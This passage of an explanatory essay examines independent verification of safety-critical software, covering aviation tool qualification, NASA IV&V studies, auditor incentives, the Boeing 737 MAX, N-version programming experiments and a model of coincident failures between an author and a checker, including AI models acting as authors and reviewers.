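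ISO 26262 also makes a sensible exception to the sliding scale. The hazard analysis, which determines a car function's level, needs an I3 review whatever the level turns out to be. Otherwise, a team that wanted less scrutiny could understate the danger and then choose a friendly reviewer for the analysis.

### When a tool takes the place of the second person

DO-178C, like its predecessor DO-178B, allows a tool to do the work of the independent person in verification. *DAL A*, an online guide to DO-178B, explains that a tool must be qualified before it replaces a human review. Qualification is a process for showing that people can trust the tool's results. DO-178C refers to a companion document, DO-330, for the details.

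For ordinary tools this makes sense. A program that records which lines of code the tests have run is more reliable than a tired engineer with a printout. LDRA's *aviation software independent verification of safety critical software* argues that qualified tools can help to eliminate human bias. LDRA has an interest in this argument because it sells such tools, but it is right that a program recording line coverage has no financial or personal stake in the result.

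An AI reviewer would presumably enter by the same route, since DO-178C's independent checker is either a person or a tool. Qualification becomes necessary when a tool replaces or reduces an activity that the standard requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. There are five tool qualification levels, and the danger that the tool presents determines which one applies:

- A tool that writes part of the aircraft's software could insert an error. For level A software it needs level 1, the strictest.
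- A tool that only checks could miss an error, and it normally needs level 5, the lightest.
- If the company uses that checking tool's results to justify dropping other checks as well, the requirement rises to level 4 for level A and B software.

An AI author would therefore have to meet much stricter requirements than an AI reviewer. Level 1 also covers how the tool's maker developed it, in about as much detail as is required for the aircraft software. Nobody can currently trace the billions of numbers in a large language model to written requirements, so such a model probably can't meet Level 1. Instead, people or qualified tools could verify the AI-written code as they would a programmer's. IEEE's 2004 edition similarly gives any tool that inserts or translates code the same integrity level as the code it affects. Its examples are compilers and code generators, but the wording seems to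 fit a coding agent too.

Level 5 is more realistic for an AI reviewer, because the aircraft company doesn't need the tool maker's development records. The company still has to write down what it needs the tool to do, show that the tool does it in the environment where engineers will use it, and track the exact version. Each of these would be awkward when the tool is a language model.

The first difficulty is writing a requirement that engineers can test. They can test "report every variable that the program reads before setting it", but not "find serious mistakes". The company could narrow the reviewer's task to something testable, like "report every place where the program replaces a missing sensor reading with a number", which would catch the flaw in the vaccine alarm. But a conventional analysis tool might do this narrow task just as well, and the company would get no credit for the broad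 judgement that made an AI reviewer attractive.

A model can produce different comments on the same code from one run to the next, so a single successful demonstration of the reviewer proves little. Suppose the company plants 300 separate faults in sample programs and the reviewer finds all of them. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of a perfect score would be about 5% (0.99^300). The company could then be fairly confident that the miss rate is below 1%, but only for faults like the planted ones. It would also need to keep using the version it tested, because the results would no longer apply if a supplier replaced the model behind an online service.

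The company could try to avoid qualification by having an engineer verify the AI reviewer's output. The engineer can check whether each reported fault is real, but when the reviewer reports none, she would have to review the code herself to confirm that there were none to find. An AI reviewer that hasn't been qualified can still be a useful extra check, but it can't replace the independent human review.

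Qualification also assesses the tool without regard to who wrote the code. The reviewer might find all 300 planted faults because human engineers invented them, yet miss the mistakes that an AI author tends to make. This is a serious possibility if the reviewer and the author are the same model. A tool that counts lines has no comparable link to the author, which is probably why the allowance caused little concern.

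### What the rules leave unmeasured

All these standards regulate people and organisations. They cover the checker's employer, manager, budget, authority, tasks and records. An auditor can confirm most of this from contracts, organisation charts and signatures, which makes the rules easier to enforce.

The standards' requirements for independence do not include a measured rate at which the checker misses the same faults as the author. Rapita Systems lists a maximum rate of one in a billion for catastrophic failures at level A, which in aviation means per flight hour. That limit applies to failures of the aircraft's systems, not to how often a second engineer overlooks what the first one overlooked. NASA requires its IV&V team to measure its work and look for ways to improve, but a team can count the defects it found much more easily than those that it and the developers both missed.

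DO-178C only implicitly justifies even its overall assumption that following the standard produces adequately safe software. NASA's Explicate '78 project therefore set out the reasoning contained in or implied by the standard, in a report that the FAA published. The aviation industry has long experience with these methods, so the lack of a written argument doesn't make them ineffective, but it does make it hard to tell how much independence contributes, and therefore what would be lost if something other than a person did the second check.

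AI systems make the gap more obvious. An engineer who asks a model to write a function and then reviews the result might count as an independent reviewer, because she did not type the code, or as its developer, because she gave the instructions and accepted the answer. Treating her as the developer seems safer, since she has already decided how the function should work. Or suppose that one company's model writes the code and another company's model reviews it. An auditor could easily confirm that the two companies have separate managers and budgets, but would not learn from this whether the second model also stores missing readings as zero.

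## Does independent checking work better, and what does it cost?

Organisations have paid for independent checking for more than fifty years, but few have measured whether it gives them better software. NASA ran or funded most of the studies. Most compare only a handful of projects, and their findings conflict on whether the extra checking saves more than it costs. The strongest experiment on whether it matters who chooses and pays the checker is about factory pollution in India.

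### What share of the faults did the checker find?

IEEE 1012 includes a measure of how effective V&V has been. It divides the number of faults that V&V found by the number that all sources found, including developers and users.

Suppose two clinics each buy a program with 50 faults. In both cases, the developers test the program first, a checker examines the version they hand over, and the nurses encounter the remaining faults.

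| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the developers found | 10 | 40 |
| Faults the checker found | 10 | 10 |
| Faults the nurses found in use | 30 | 0 |
| Effectiveness ratio | 10/50 = 20% | 10/50 = 20% |
| Share caught of the faults that reached the checker | 10/40 = 25% | 10/10 = 100% |

The ratio is 20% at both clinics, although clinic A's checker missed three-quarters of the faults she could have found and clinic B's missed none. A low ratio can therefore mean a poor checker or good developers. The last row of the table is more informative, but a clinic can fill it in only after the nurses have used the program for some time. Neither measure includes faults that nobody notices.

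A high ratio isn't clearly a good sign either. Developers who stop testing because somebody else will do it leave more faults for the checker to find, which raises the ratio. But Air Force representatives told the National Research Council that the mere presence of a capable independent team gives developers a reason to work more carefully. A checker who has that effect finds fewer faults, which lowers the ratio.

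*Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004) gives defect counts for ten releases of the Space Shuttle flight software. The IV&V contractor filed 51 reports in the three most serious grades, and the developer of the primary software recorded 1,095 defects. The contractor's share was about 4% overall. It was under 3% during requirements and development, and rose to about 11% after the developer had released the software to NASA, when the easier defects had gone.

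These percentages are rough, because about half of the contractor's serious reports led to no change in the software, and a single report could cover 10 or 20 issues. The contractor also examined the backup software, while the developer's total covers only the primary software. Even with a share of 4%, the contract could still have been good value. Over about ten years, the contractor's serious reports led to 80 proposed changes, 13 of which concerned problems that could have endangered a mission.

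### One team with a separate checker and one without

A fairer test gives two teams the same job and provides only one of them with an independent checker. *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999) describes such a study, funded by NASA's Langley Research Center. Two groups each designed, coded and tested their own program from identical requirements. One group also had an IV&V team, which used a method based on the US Army's Software Engineering Evaluation System. In each phase, the researchers recorded the faults found and the time taken to remove them.

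*Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000) reports that the group with the separate IV&V team found its errors a full phase earlier, for example during design instead of coding, needed half the effort to remove them, and wrote better documentation. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), a technical report on the same study, adds that the group's finished program was substantially more robust in a test of whether it operated correctly.

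The main weakness is that the study compared only one group with IV&V and one without. If the IV&V group happened to have better programmers, it could have produced the same results without IV&V. The researchers ran statistical tests, but a large number of faults can't make up for having only two groups. Similarly, a doctor who gave a drug to one patient and nothing to another could take a hundred readings from each and still not know whether the drug or the patient explained the difference.

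*A Study and Project-Based Evaluation of the Software Engineering Evaluation System (SEES)* (1997) calls the study a "quasi-experiment" and presents it as preparation for a true experiment, which would be costly. Several years later, Zelkowitz and Rus looked for comparable results and found quantitative studies of IV&V "quite rare"; they cited this study as the controlled one.

The comparison also mixes the effect of independence with the effect of extra work. Arthur and Nance say that both groups did some V&V and only one had an independent team, but that team also meant more people reading the documents. To separate the two effects, they would have had to give the other group the same number of checkers, who reported to the developers' managers.

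This study's results appeared in a series of reports, beginning with *Reducing the Mean Time to Remove Faults Through Early Fault Detection* (1996), and should be counted only once as evidence. Arthur and Groener (1997), in *An Assessment of SEES Based on Operational Experiences*, date the study to the autumn of 1995.

### NASA's own trials and records

An earlier trial at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center was much less encouraging. Page presented the results in *Methodology Evaluation* at a software workshop in 1981. Goddard had added a separate checking team to two satellite ground software projects and compared them with two similar projects from a few years before. The team checked the requirements and design, ran its own system tests, and reported all the problems it found without fixing them.

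It did well on the requirements. The share of errors recorded from the start of coding onwards that were requirements errors was 84% to 90% lower, and the developers had very few late surprises. An error of this kind made the first vaccine alarm useless, and a separate reader seems well placed to catch such errors. Little else improved. Complicated design errors were no rarer, and the software had more errors per line in operation than the average for similar projects.

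It was also expensive. Page put the cost of the two projects at about 85% above that of the earlier pair, though the earlier pair seem to have been unusually cheap. The developers needed 2.2 staff-months per thousand lines of code, against an average of 1.7 for this kind of software, and the checking team added another 16% to 18%, bringing the total to roughly 50% above the average. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, the published account, concludes that the method improved neither the process nor the product in these cases.

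The unfavourable result from four projects and the favourable one from two groups both rest on too few cases to settle whether IV&V works. Page admitted that Goddard had made many mistakes on its first attempt, and expected the method to be worthwhile on larger projects. The checkers also worked for the same contractor as the developers, though in a different part of the company, so Goddard had not tried a fully separate organisation.

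The Shuttle's record looks better. Zelkowitz and Rus counted the errors in flown software that were of the most serious grade, meaning they could cause an explosion or a loss of control. Nine had flown before IV&V began in 1988, three of them in code that never ran. Only one flew between then and 1999, also in code that never ran.

IV&V may not account for all of this. NASA was improving other parts of its software work over the same years, and there was no Shuttle programme without IV&V for comparison. People had also had less time to find errors in the newer releases. Zelkowitz and Rus accept that other improvements may have helped find errors earlier, but still write that IV&V "definitely" had an impact. The 80 proposed changes support that, but don't show how many of the problems somebody else would have caught before launch.

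The Shuttle is also a poor test of financial independence. Zelkowitz and Rus describe the IV&V budget as independent of the developer's, but the Shuttle programme funded both. Their results are better evidence for having a second company check the software than for having someone outside the programme pay that company.

NASA's remaining evaluations are even weaker. *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness* (Neal, McCaugherty et al., 1997) classified 695 errors that the IV&V team had found in the software that updated the Shuttle's settings on launch day. In components where the team had a full set of documents to check from the start, it found 88% of these errors before coding began, compared with only 25% in the other components.

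This is partly true simply because a team can't find errors in documents it doesn't have. Neal and colleagues acknowledged that they had no cost data from the project and did not know how serious the errors were, but they still accepted the hypothesis that IV&V had reduced the project's lifetime cost. One of them worked for Intermetrics, the company that had done the checking.

*Independent Verification and Validation of Software* (2003), an audit by NASA's inspector general, found that the agency had no complete list of the projects it should have assessed for IV&V. The auditors found a $72 million laboratory for the International Space Station that nobody had assessed, and its managers then concluded that it did need IV&V. The audit did not measure how well IV&V worked.

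### Does the checking pay for itself?

Arthur and Nance strongly favour IV&V. They cite an estimate from a 1992 book by R. O. Lewis that it adds 10% to 18% to the cost of development, with lower percentages on larger projects. They also cite a 1981 report by J. W. Radatz, which estimated that cheaper repairs recovered 92% to 180% of the cost of IV&V when it began with the requirements, but only 20% to 28% when it began with coding.

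On a $10 million project that spends $1.5 million on IV&V, the result of starting early would therefore range from a loss of $120,000 to a gain of $1.2 million. If IV&V started at the coding stage, the customer would lose at least $1.08 million. Any estimate of the savings is partly a guess, because nobody can observe what an error would have cost if people had found it later.

The argument depends on errors becoming more expensive to fix as a project goes on. An often-quoted estimate by the software engineer Barry Boehm is that an error that costs $1 to fix in the requirements costs $20 during coding and $100 once the software is in use. Goddard's records support the general pattern. By Page's figures, an error found in operation took about seven to ten times as much effort to correct as one found during coding.

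Even so, the Goddard projects saved very little, because the separate team did not move many errors to an earlier stage. Developers on the past projects had found 18% to 23% of their errors after acceptance testing began, when the customer's testers take over. With the separate team, the share was still 16% to 18%. Dealing with the team also slowed the developers down, which Page listed among the reasons for the extra cost. An IV&V team has to find many errors early to offset that cost.

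A customer may have good reasons to buy IV&V even if it never pays for itself in this way. In the late 1990s, IV&V took about 3% of NASA's annual spending on developing and assuring the Shuttle's software. If that money prevented the loss of even one crew, most people would consider it well spent, whether or not it also made the programming cheaper. For the program that prints the clinic's letters, the checking would have to save at least as much in repairs as it cost.

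### Who chooses and pays the auditor

None of these studies varied who paid the checker while keeping everything else the same. The evidence on that comes from outside software. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment on environmental audits of industrial plants in Gujarat, India.

The state required these audits, but each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. An auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client to somebody more obliging. The researchers left one group of plants under this system and changed several things for the other:

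- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent agencies repeated a random selection of the measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit, while the true figures were usually higher. For airborne particles, for example, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit when 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a plant as complying when it was not. The plants then cut their emissions by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations.

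This is much stronger evidence than any of the software studies, because the researchers assigned hundreds of plants at random and checked the auditors' reports against separate measurements. It shows that how a customer hires and supervises a checker can determine whether the checker's report is true.

The experiment does not show how much of the difference came from central payment, because the researchers introduced it together with random assignment and back-checks. An auditor still paid by her client might have started reporting honestly because somebody could repeat her measurements the following week. It is also possible that an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no fear of a back-check might have stayed at home and invented the numbers. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed some groups of plants with only central payment and others with only back-checks.

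The back-checks may be the hardest part to copy for software. An inspector can hold a probe in a chimney and get the true figure, but nobody has a list of the faults that a software checker should have found. A customer could ask a second team to examine a sample of the same code, or plant some faults and count how many the checker reports. Either method would expose a checker who hadn't done the work, but some faults that both teams tend to miss would remain undetected.

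The trial also concerned only conflicts of interest. The auditors presumably knew how to measure smoke. Central payment would not have helped the tester who expected "no alarm" during a power cut, because that mistake did not come from a conflict of interest.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX is the opposite case, because Boeing employed the people who checked the plane for the regulator. Two of these planes crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

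The FAA had certified the aircraft, but US law allows it to delegate much of the detailed work to the manufacturer's engineers, who decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the rules. Boeing employed and paid these engineers. The practical argument for this arrangement is that the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could not easily hire enough specialists to replace them.

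The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who did this work on the MAX in October 2019. In its final report in September 2020, the US House transportation committee cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the engineers who responded said they had experienced undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

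The committee also found that some of these engineers knew about a flight simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause. The pilot considered the result catastrophic. Checkers inside a company often have such relevant knowledge, but the committee found no evidence that these engineers had shared it with the FAA.

Independent employees might not have prevented the crashes. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within a few seconds, and an outside engineer might have accepted the same assumption. The committee also criticised FAA managers for overruling their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, so working for the government did not guarantee independence either. This is also only one aircraft, studied closely because it crashed, and manufacturers' engineers have approved many other designs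 that did not crash.

An expert panel requested by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the supervision of these engineers, leaving fewer opportunities for interference. But the panel thought managers could still retaliate through decisions about salaries and whom to furlough first. In the terms used for software, the engineers had gained some managerial independence without much financial independence.

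### Slower findings and lost knowledge

Besides charging a fee, a separate team can add delay. The Air Force told the National Research Council that the further an IV&V team is from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings take to reach them. A tester at the next desk might mention the power cut on the day the developer writes the vaccine alarm, while an outside firm might report it a month later, when three other programs already rely on a missing reading being stored as zero. Late repairs cost more, so the delay uses up some of the money that early checking was supposed to save.

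An outside checker also has to learn the system. The council noted that a team inside the developing company needs less time for this, which makes it cheaper and more efficient. On the Shuttle, 64 of the IV&V contractor's 164 serious reports did not describe a defect. Often the software was correct but the documents were incomplete, and somebody had to spend time explaining this. Zelkowitz and Rus see the explanations as useful because they exposed unclear documents that might have misled the next reader. That may well be true for software that engineers will keep changing for twenty years, but a small project could find such reports a nuisance.

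Separate checking can also strain relations between teams. Page called the separate team at Goddard "a management headache" because the manager had two groups competing for computer time and complaining about each other. Fifteen years later, Easterbrook (1996), in *The Role of Independent V&V in Upstream Software Development Processes*, found that communication and coordination were still a problem for IV&V.

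People who favour closer integration argue that these costs are avoidable and that checking doesn't get its value from distance. The council itself wrote that V&V is most valuable for the interaction between developers and checkers, because constant feedback lets developers build in safety from the beginning. By that argument, a checker who waits until the end to report has missed most of the opportunity to help them do so.

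Goddard later tried something close to this. Waligora and Coon's *Improving the Software Testing Process in NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory* describes a change the laboratory made in 1992. Until then, developers had tested each finished system, and a second group representing the users had then repeated much of the same testing. The laboratory replaced both rounds with a single independent test team inside the software organisation, staffed by people with experience of operating satellites. The testers started work as soon as the first part of a system was ready, while the developers wrote the next part.

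Waligora and Coon compared nine projects that used the new arrangement with six recent ones that had not. The nine needed 23% less effort per new line of code and spent 31% of their total effort on testing, compared with 41% for the other six. Much of the saving came from dropping the developers' own round of system tests, so the result is stronger evidence against duplicate testing than for independence. But it shows that a separate test team doesn't have to make a project more expensive, as the 1981 team did.

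It is harder to tell whether the software was any better. Recorded errors fell from 2.8 to 1.5 per thousand lines, but Waligora and Coon pointed out that this could mean either better software or testers who missed more, the same ambiguity as at the two clinics. Errors found in operation would have settled this, but most of the systems had only just gone into use. Waligora and Coon still recommended the arrangement as the standard for future projects and wrote that performance had improved "without sacrificing quality", which their data could not yet support.

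The stronger objection to integration is the council's warning that embedded checkers may approve the group's mistakes without noticing them. But talking to the developers every day is different from depending on them for a salary. The council expected even a fully separate IV&V team to work closely with the developers, so that its findings reached them quickly. A customer can therefore seat the checkers near the developers and still keep the checkers' managers and budget separate.

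Checkers who work alongside the developer risk losing their fresh view of the problem, but they can partly protect it by working out their expected results first. For the vaccine alarm, that might delay the first conversation with the developer by a day or two, much less than the month they would wait for an outside report.

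## Why do separate people make the same mistakes?

A checker who works out the expected results before talking to the developer can still repeat the developer's mistake, as the outside tester of the vaccine alarm did. The value of a second person depends on how often this happens.

The 2004 edition of IEEE 1012 assumes that separate people rarely make the same mistakes. One of its annexes suggests ways to check reused software whose original documents are missing. In one of these, the checkers write a small replica of the program, run the same tests on both and investigate any differences. The standard acknowledges that an error in the replica could hide a similar error in the program, but says, without giving evidence, that the likelihood of two independent sources making similar errors "should be small or unlikely".

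### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

N-version programming relies on the same assumption. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. With only two versions, it can at least detect that they disagree. Swedish State Railways used two programs around Gothenburg, and a disagreement turned the signals red.

Assuming that programs fail independently is attractive because it lets engineers claim a very low failure rate without running the tests needed to demonstrate it. Two programs fail independently if one program's failure on a case does not make the other's failure on it more likely. If each fails once in 1,000 uses, both will fail together only once in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate of one in 1,000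 or better takes about 4,600 tests without a failure. For one in a million, it would take about 4.6 million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program took a set of radar points, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. All the students worked from the same specification, which the researchers had corrected after an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

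Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They used a different set for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already run several million cases in the earlier experiment. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the 28th program's.

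Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight of the 27 programs failed at once. Engineers call such joint failures common-mode failures.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher doesn't explain them. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others.

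One of these mistakes concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case, and the specification was not at fault. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 of those cases.

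The same mistake doesn't always produce joint failures, though. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounded numbers. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times. Conversely, Knight and Leveson later reported that many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the programs. The same difficult inputs exposed these different faults.

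About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. One explanation is that some parts of the problem are hard for everybody. When the researchers asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Another explanation is that ordinary testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones, because the people who write the tests overlook the same things as the people who write the programs.

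The programmers in the experiment were students, the longest program was about 1,000 lines, and every program solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers and again found more joint failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently.

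Using three versions still greatly reduced failures on average in the experiment. The average failure rate was 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a majority vote among three. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for three would have been about 0.000001. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### The dispute over the experiment

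The result cast doubt on a method engineers were already using in aircraft. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, argued that Knight and Leveson had not really tested it. He wrote that their figures measured the quality of "their casual programming process" and that stricter development would have removed most of the faults. He and three of his former students criticised the small problem, the testing and the lack of required methods. They also pointed to their own experiment with six programs in six languages. The teams had removed 82 faults before the researchers accepted the programs, and only one pair was identical.

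Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first publishing their result. They argued that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, since different faults can cause failures on the same case. The UCLA group had published no failure rates for its six programs and had not tested whether the programs failed independently. Its 64-page specification also set out exact algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ than Knight and Leveson's short one did.

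Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. John Kelly, one of the critics, had taken part in the experiment. Knight and Leveson said the results confirmed that the programs did not fail independently.

They were defending their own work, but their main point was right. A claim of statistical independence needs a statistical test, and their critics had not done one. The critics could still be right that a stricter process would reduce joint failures, but nobody had tested this by comparing two processes on the same problem.

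Another objection, from Mark Joseph, matters more for checking. Knight and Leveson counted a three-program system as failing whenever at least two of its programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed. Joseph replied that such a system gives a wrong result only if the wrong answers are similar. Knight and Leveson answered that a system has also failed if it produces no result when somebody needs one, which is true of an aircraft in flight. But when someone compares two programs before release, two different wrong answers are useful because the disagreement reveals a fault. This doesn't help with a program that answers only yes or no, like the vaccine alarm, because two versions that are both wrong must give the same answer.

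Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence where reliability must be extremely high. If two programs should fail together only once in a billion hours, a test of realistic length will almost certainly show no joint failures, whether or not the assumption is true.

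### How hard cases defeat both people

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains mathematically how people who never communicate can still fail together. Its model concerns programs that run side by side. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) adapts the model to an author and a checker.

Let x be a case that the software must handle, such as a power cut. Let b(x) be the chance that the author makes an error on that case, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses the error if there is one. E[ ] is the average over all cases, weighted by how often each comes up in use.

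1. Consider a single case. If the author and checker work separately, whether the author happens to slip on it tells us nothing about whether the checker will. The chance that an error gets past both is b(x) × t(x).
2. Average this over all the cases. The escape rate, which is the share of cases where an error gets past both people, is E[b × t].
3. Split each chance into its average and its deviation from that average, so that b = E[b] + (b − E[b]), and likewise for t. Multiply the two and take the average again. The deviations average to zero, so two of the four terms vanish and the result is:

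**E[b × t] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)**

The first term on the right is the escape rate under independence. The second is the covariance, the average of (b − E[b]) × (t − E[t]). It is positive when the checker tends to miss more on the cases where the author makes more errors.

Suppose half of the alarm's cases are easy, such as an ordinary reading of 12 °C, and half are hard, such as power cuts and broken sensors.

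| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the author errs (b) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Chance that the checker misses the error (t) | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Chance that an error escapes both (b × t) | 0.002 | 0.140 | 0.071 |

If the two people failed independently, the escape rate would be 0.11 × 0.40 = 0.044. The true rate is 0.071, and the difference is the covariance of 0.027. In 1,000 cases, about 71 errors would get past both people instead of 44. Dividing the true rate by the rate expected under independence gives a coincident-failure ratio of about 1.6.

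Ten out of every eleven of the author's errors are in hard cases, where the checker misses 70% of errors. She therefore misses about 65% of the author's errors, even though her miss rate averaged over all cases is 40%.

Neither person copied from the other in this example. If the checker had read the author's notes first, the two might also have failed together more often on each individual case, in which case step 1 would no longer hold. Keeping the author's reasoning from her would prevent that, but it would not change the covariance, because the hard cases would still be hard for both.

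In Eckhardt and Lee's original model, both programs come from the same population of programmers. The functions b and t are then the same, so the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative. On average, two such programs fail independently only if every case is equally hard. Making everyone more careful won't produce independence if some cases remain harder than others. A particular pair of programs may still fail on different cases, since the result is an average over many pairs.

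The prediction can be far off. In one of their invented examples, the average program failed on two cases in 10,000, and the goal was a failure rate below one in a billion. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would be enough. With the differences in difficulty they assumed, it would take 17. They had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so the exact numbers matter less than the size of the gap.

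A majority vote helps only on cases that most programmers get right. On other cases, adding voters can make the result worse. If 60% of programmers get a certain case wrong, one programmer chosen at random has a 60% chance of being wrong, but a majority vote has about a 65% chance of being wrong with three programmers and 68% with five.

### Choosing a checker with different weaknesses

The covariance can also be negative. Littlewood and Miller made this point in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), which extended the model to programs developed by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own pattern of hard and easy cases. If the cases that are hard with one method tend to be easy with the other, the two programs will fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

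A checker with the opposite strengths would miss 70% of the same author's errors in the easy cases and 10% in the hard ones. Her average miss rate is still 40%, so assuming independence still gives an escape rate of 0.044. But the true rate is now half of 0.02 × 0.70 plus half of 0.20 × 0.10, which is 0.017, and the coincident-failure ratio falls to about 0.4. A refrigeration technician might be this kind of checker, because she would think of power cuts at once but could easily overlook a programming slip that affects ordinary readings.

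This shows that better-than-independent checking is possible, but a customer can't assume that a particular difference in method will achieve it. The difference has to change which cases are hard. A different programming language will not help someone who has forgotten that points at 180 degrees also lie on a line. Knight and Leveson thought that the programs in the six-language UCLA experiment differed mainly in matters such as how they passed data between routines, which would do little to prevent shared design errors.

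Forcing people to work differently also has drawbacks. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used this approach for the A320's flight-control software. Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 because keeping them separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing considered that communication an important defence against errors in the requirements. It had good reason to, because every version written from a faulty specification, like the one for the first vaccine alarm, may contain the same fault.

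### Measuring the coincident-failure ratio

Nobody can easily work out b(x) and t(x) for a real project, because that would take many authors and many checkers working on the same cases. Ghanem proposes estimating the coincident-failure ratio instead. He defines it as the observed escape rate, divided by the author's error rate multiplied by the checker's miss rate on flaws that somebody seeded independently of the author. This is the same as:

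**coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the author's own flaws ÷ miss rate on independently seeded flaws**

A ratio of 1 indicates independence. Above 1, the checker tends to miss the errors that this author makes, and below 1, the two do better than independence predicts.

To estimate it, the clinic would need a set of cases with reliable correct answers. Suppose the author handles 1,000 such cases and makes 110 errors, of which the checker misses 71, or about 65%. Someone else plants 200 flaws in correct solutions, spread across the cases as they occur in use. The checker misses 80 of these, or 40%. The ratio of the two miss rates is again about 1.6.

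With these numbers, the 95% range for the true ratio is roughly 1.3 to 2.0, so the clinic could be fairly confident that the checker and author share weaknesses. With a tenth as many flaws of each kind, the range would be about 0.8 to 3.2, and the clinic could not rule out independence.

The placement of the seeded flaws can bias the estimate even more. Simple flaws are the easiest to invent, and if nine out of ten seeded flaws were in easy cases, the checker would miss only 16% of them and the ratio would appear to be about 4. If the person planting the flaws instead copied other programmers' real mistakes, most would probably be in hard cases, and the ratio would be close to 1. That result would mean only that the checker and the author share no weaknesses beyond those that most programmers have, not that they are independent in Eckhardt and Lee's sense.

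The checker may search harder than usual if she can tell which flaws are seeded or receives them in a batch marked as a test. Her miss rate on seeded flaws would then fall, and the ratio would be too high. The clinic should therefore mix the seeded flaws with ordinary work.

Errors that nobody knows about usually bias the estimate in the other direction. Suppose the author made 20 more errors that the checker missed and that also appear in the clinic's list of correct answers. The checker's true miss rate on the author's errors would be 91 out of 130, or 70%, and the ratio would be about 1.75 instead of 1.6. The people who prepare the list may find the same cases hard as the author and checker do, so the method is likely to overlook the very errors it is supposed to count. Knight and Leveson faced the same problem with their reference program. They thought it very unlikely that all 28 programs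 shared a fault, and noted that such a fault would only have strengthened their conclusion.

Even an accurate ratio doesn't measure how good a checker is. A checker who approves everything without reading it misses all the author's flaws and all the seeded ones, so the ratio is exactly 1. A careful checker who misses 1% of errors in the easy cases and 20% in the hard ones has a ratio of about 1.7 with the same author, but lets errors through in only 2% of cases. The clinic should hire the careful checker despite the higher ratio, so it also needs to know the escape rate.

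## What is the Chinese Wall policy, and how does it work?

A project can keep the author's notes from the checker so that she doesn't repeat the author's mistakes. Financial firms separate information in a similar way for a different reason. In 1989, two British computer security specialists wrote the rules down precisely enough for a computer to enforce them.

### A consultant with rival clients

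A lawyer who advises American Airlines on product liability probably shouldn't advise United Airlines too, because she could end up using one client's secrets to help the other. She could work for McDonald's without this problem. Young introduces the policy with this example in *The Chinese Wall Policy*, a lecture for computer science students at the University of Texas.

In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, Brewer and Nash describe a market analyst at a financial firm whose clients give him confidential information. He must not advise a company if he has inside knowledge of a competitor's plans, status or standing, but he may advise companies that don't compete with each other, and he may use general market information. In the United Kingdom, the Stock Exchange's rules on this had the force of law. A firm that had followed them properly had a defence against some criminal charges, so firms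 had good reason to record who had seen what information.

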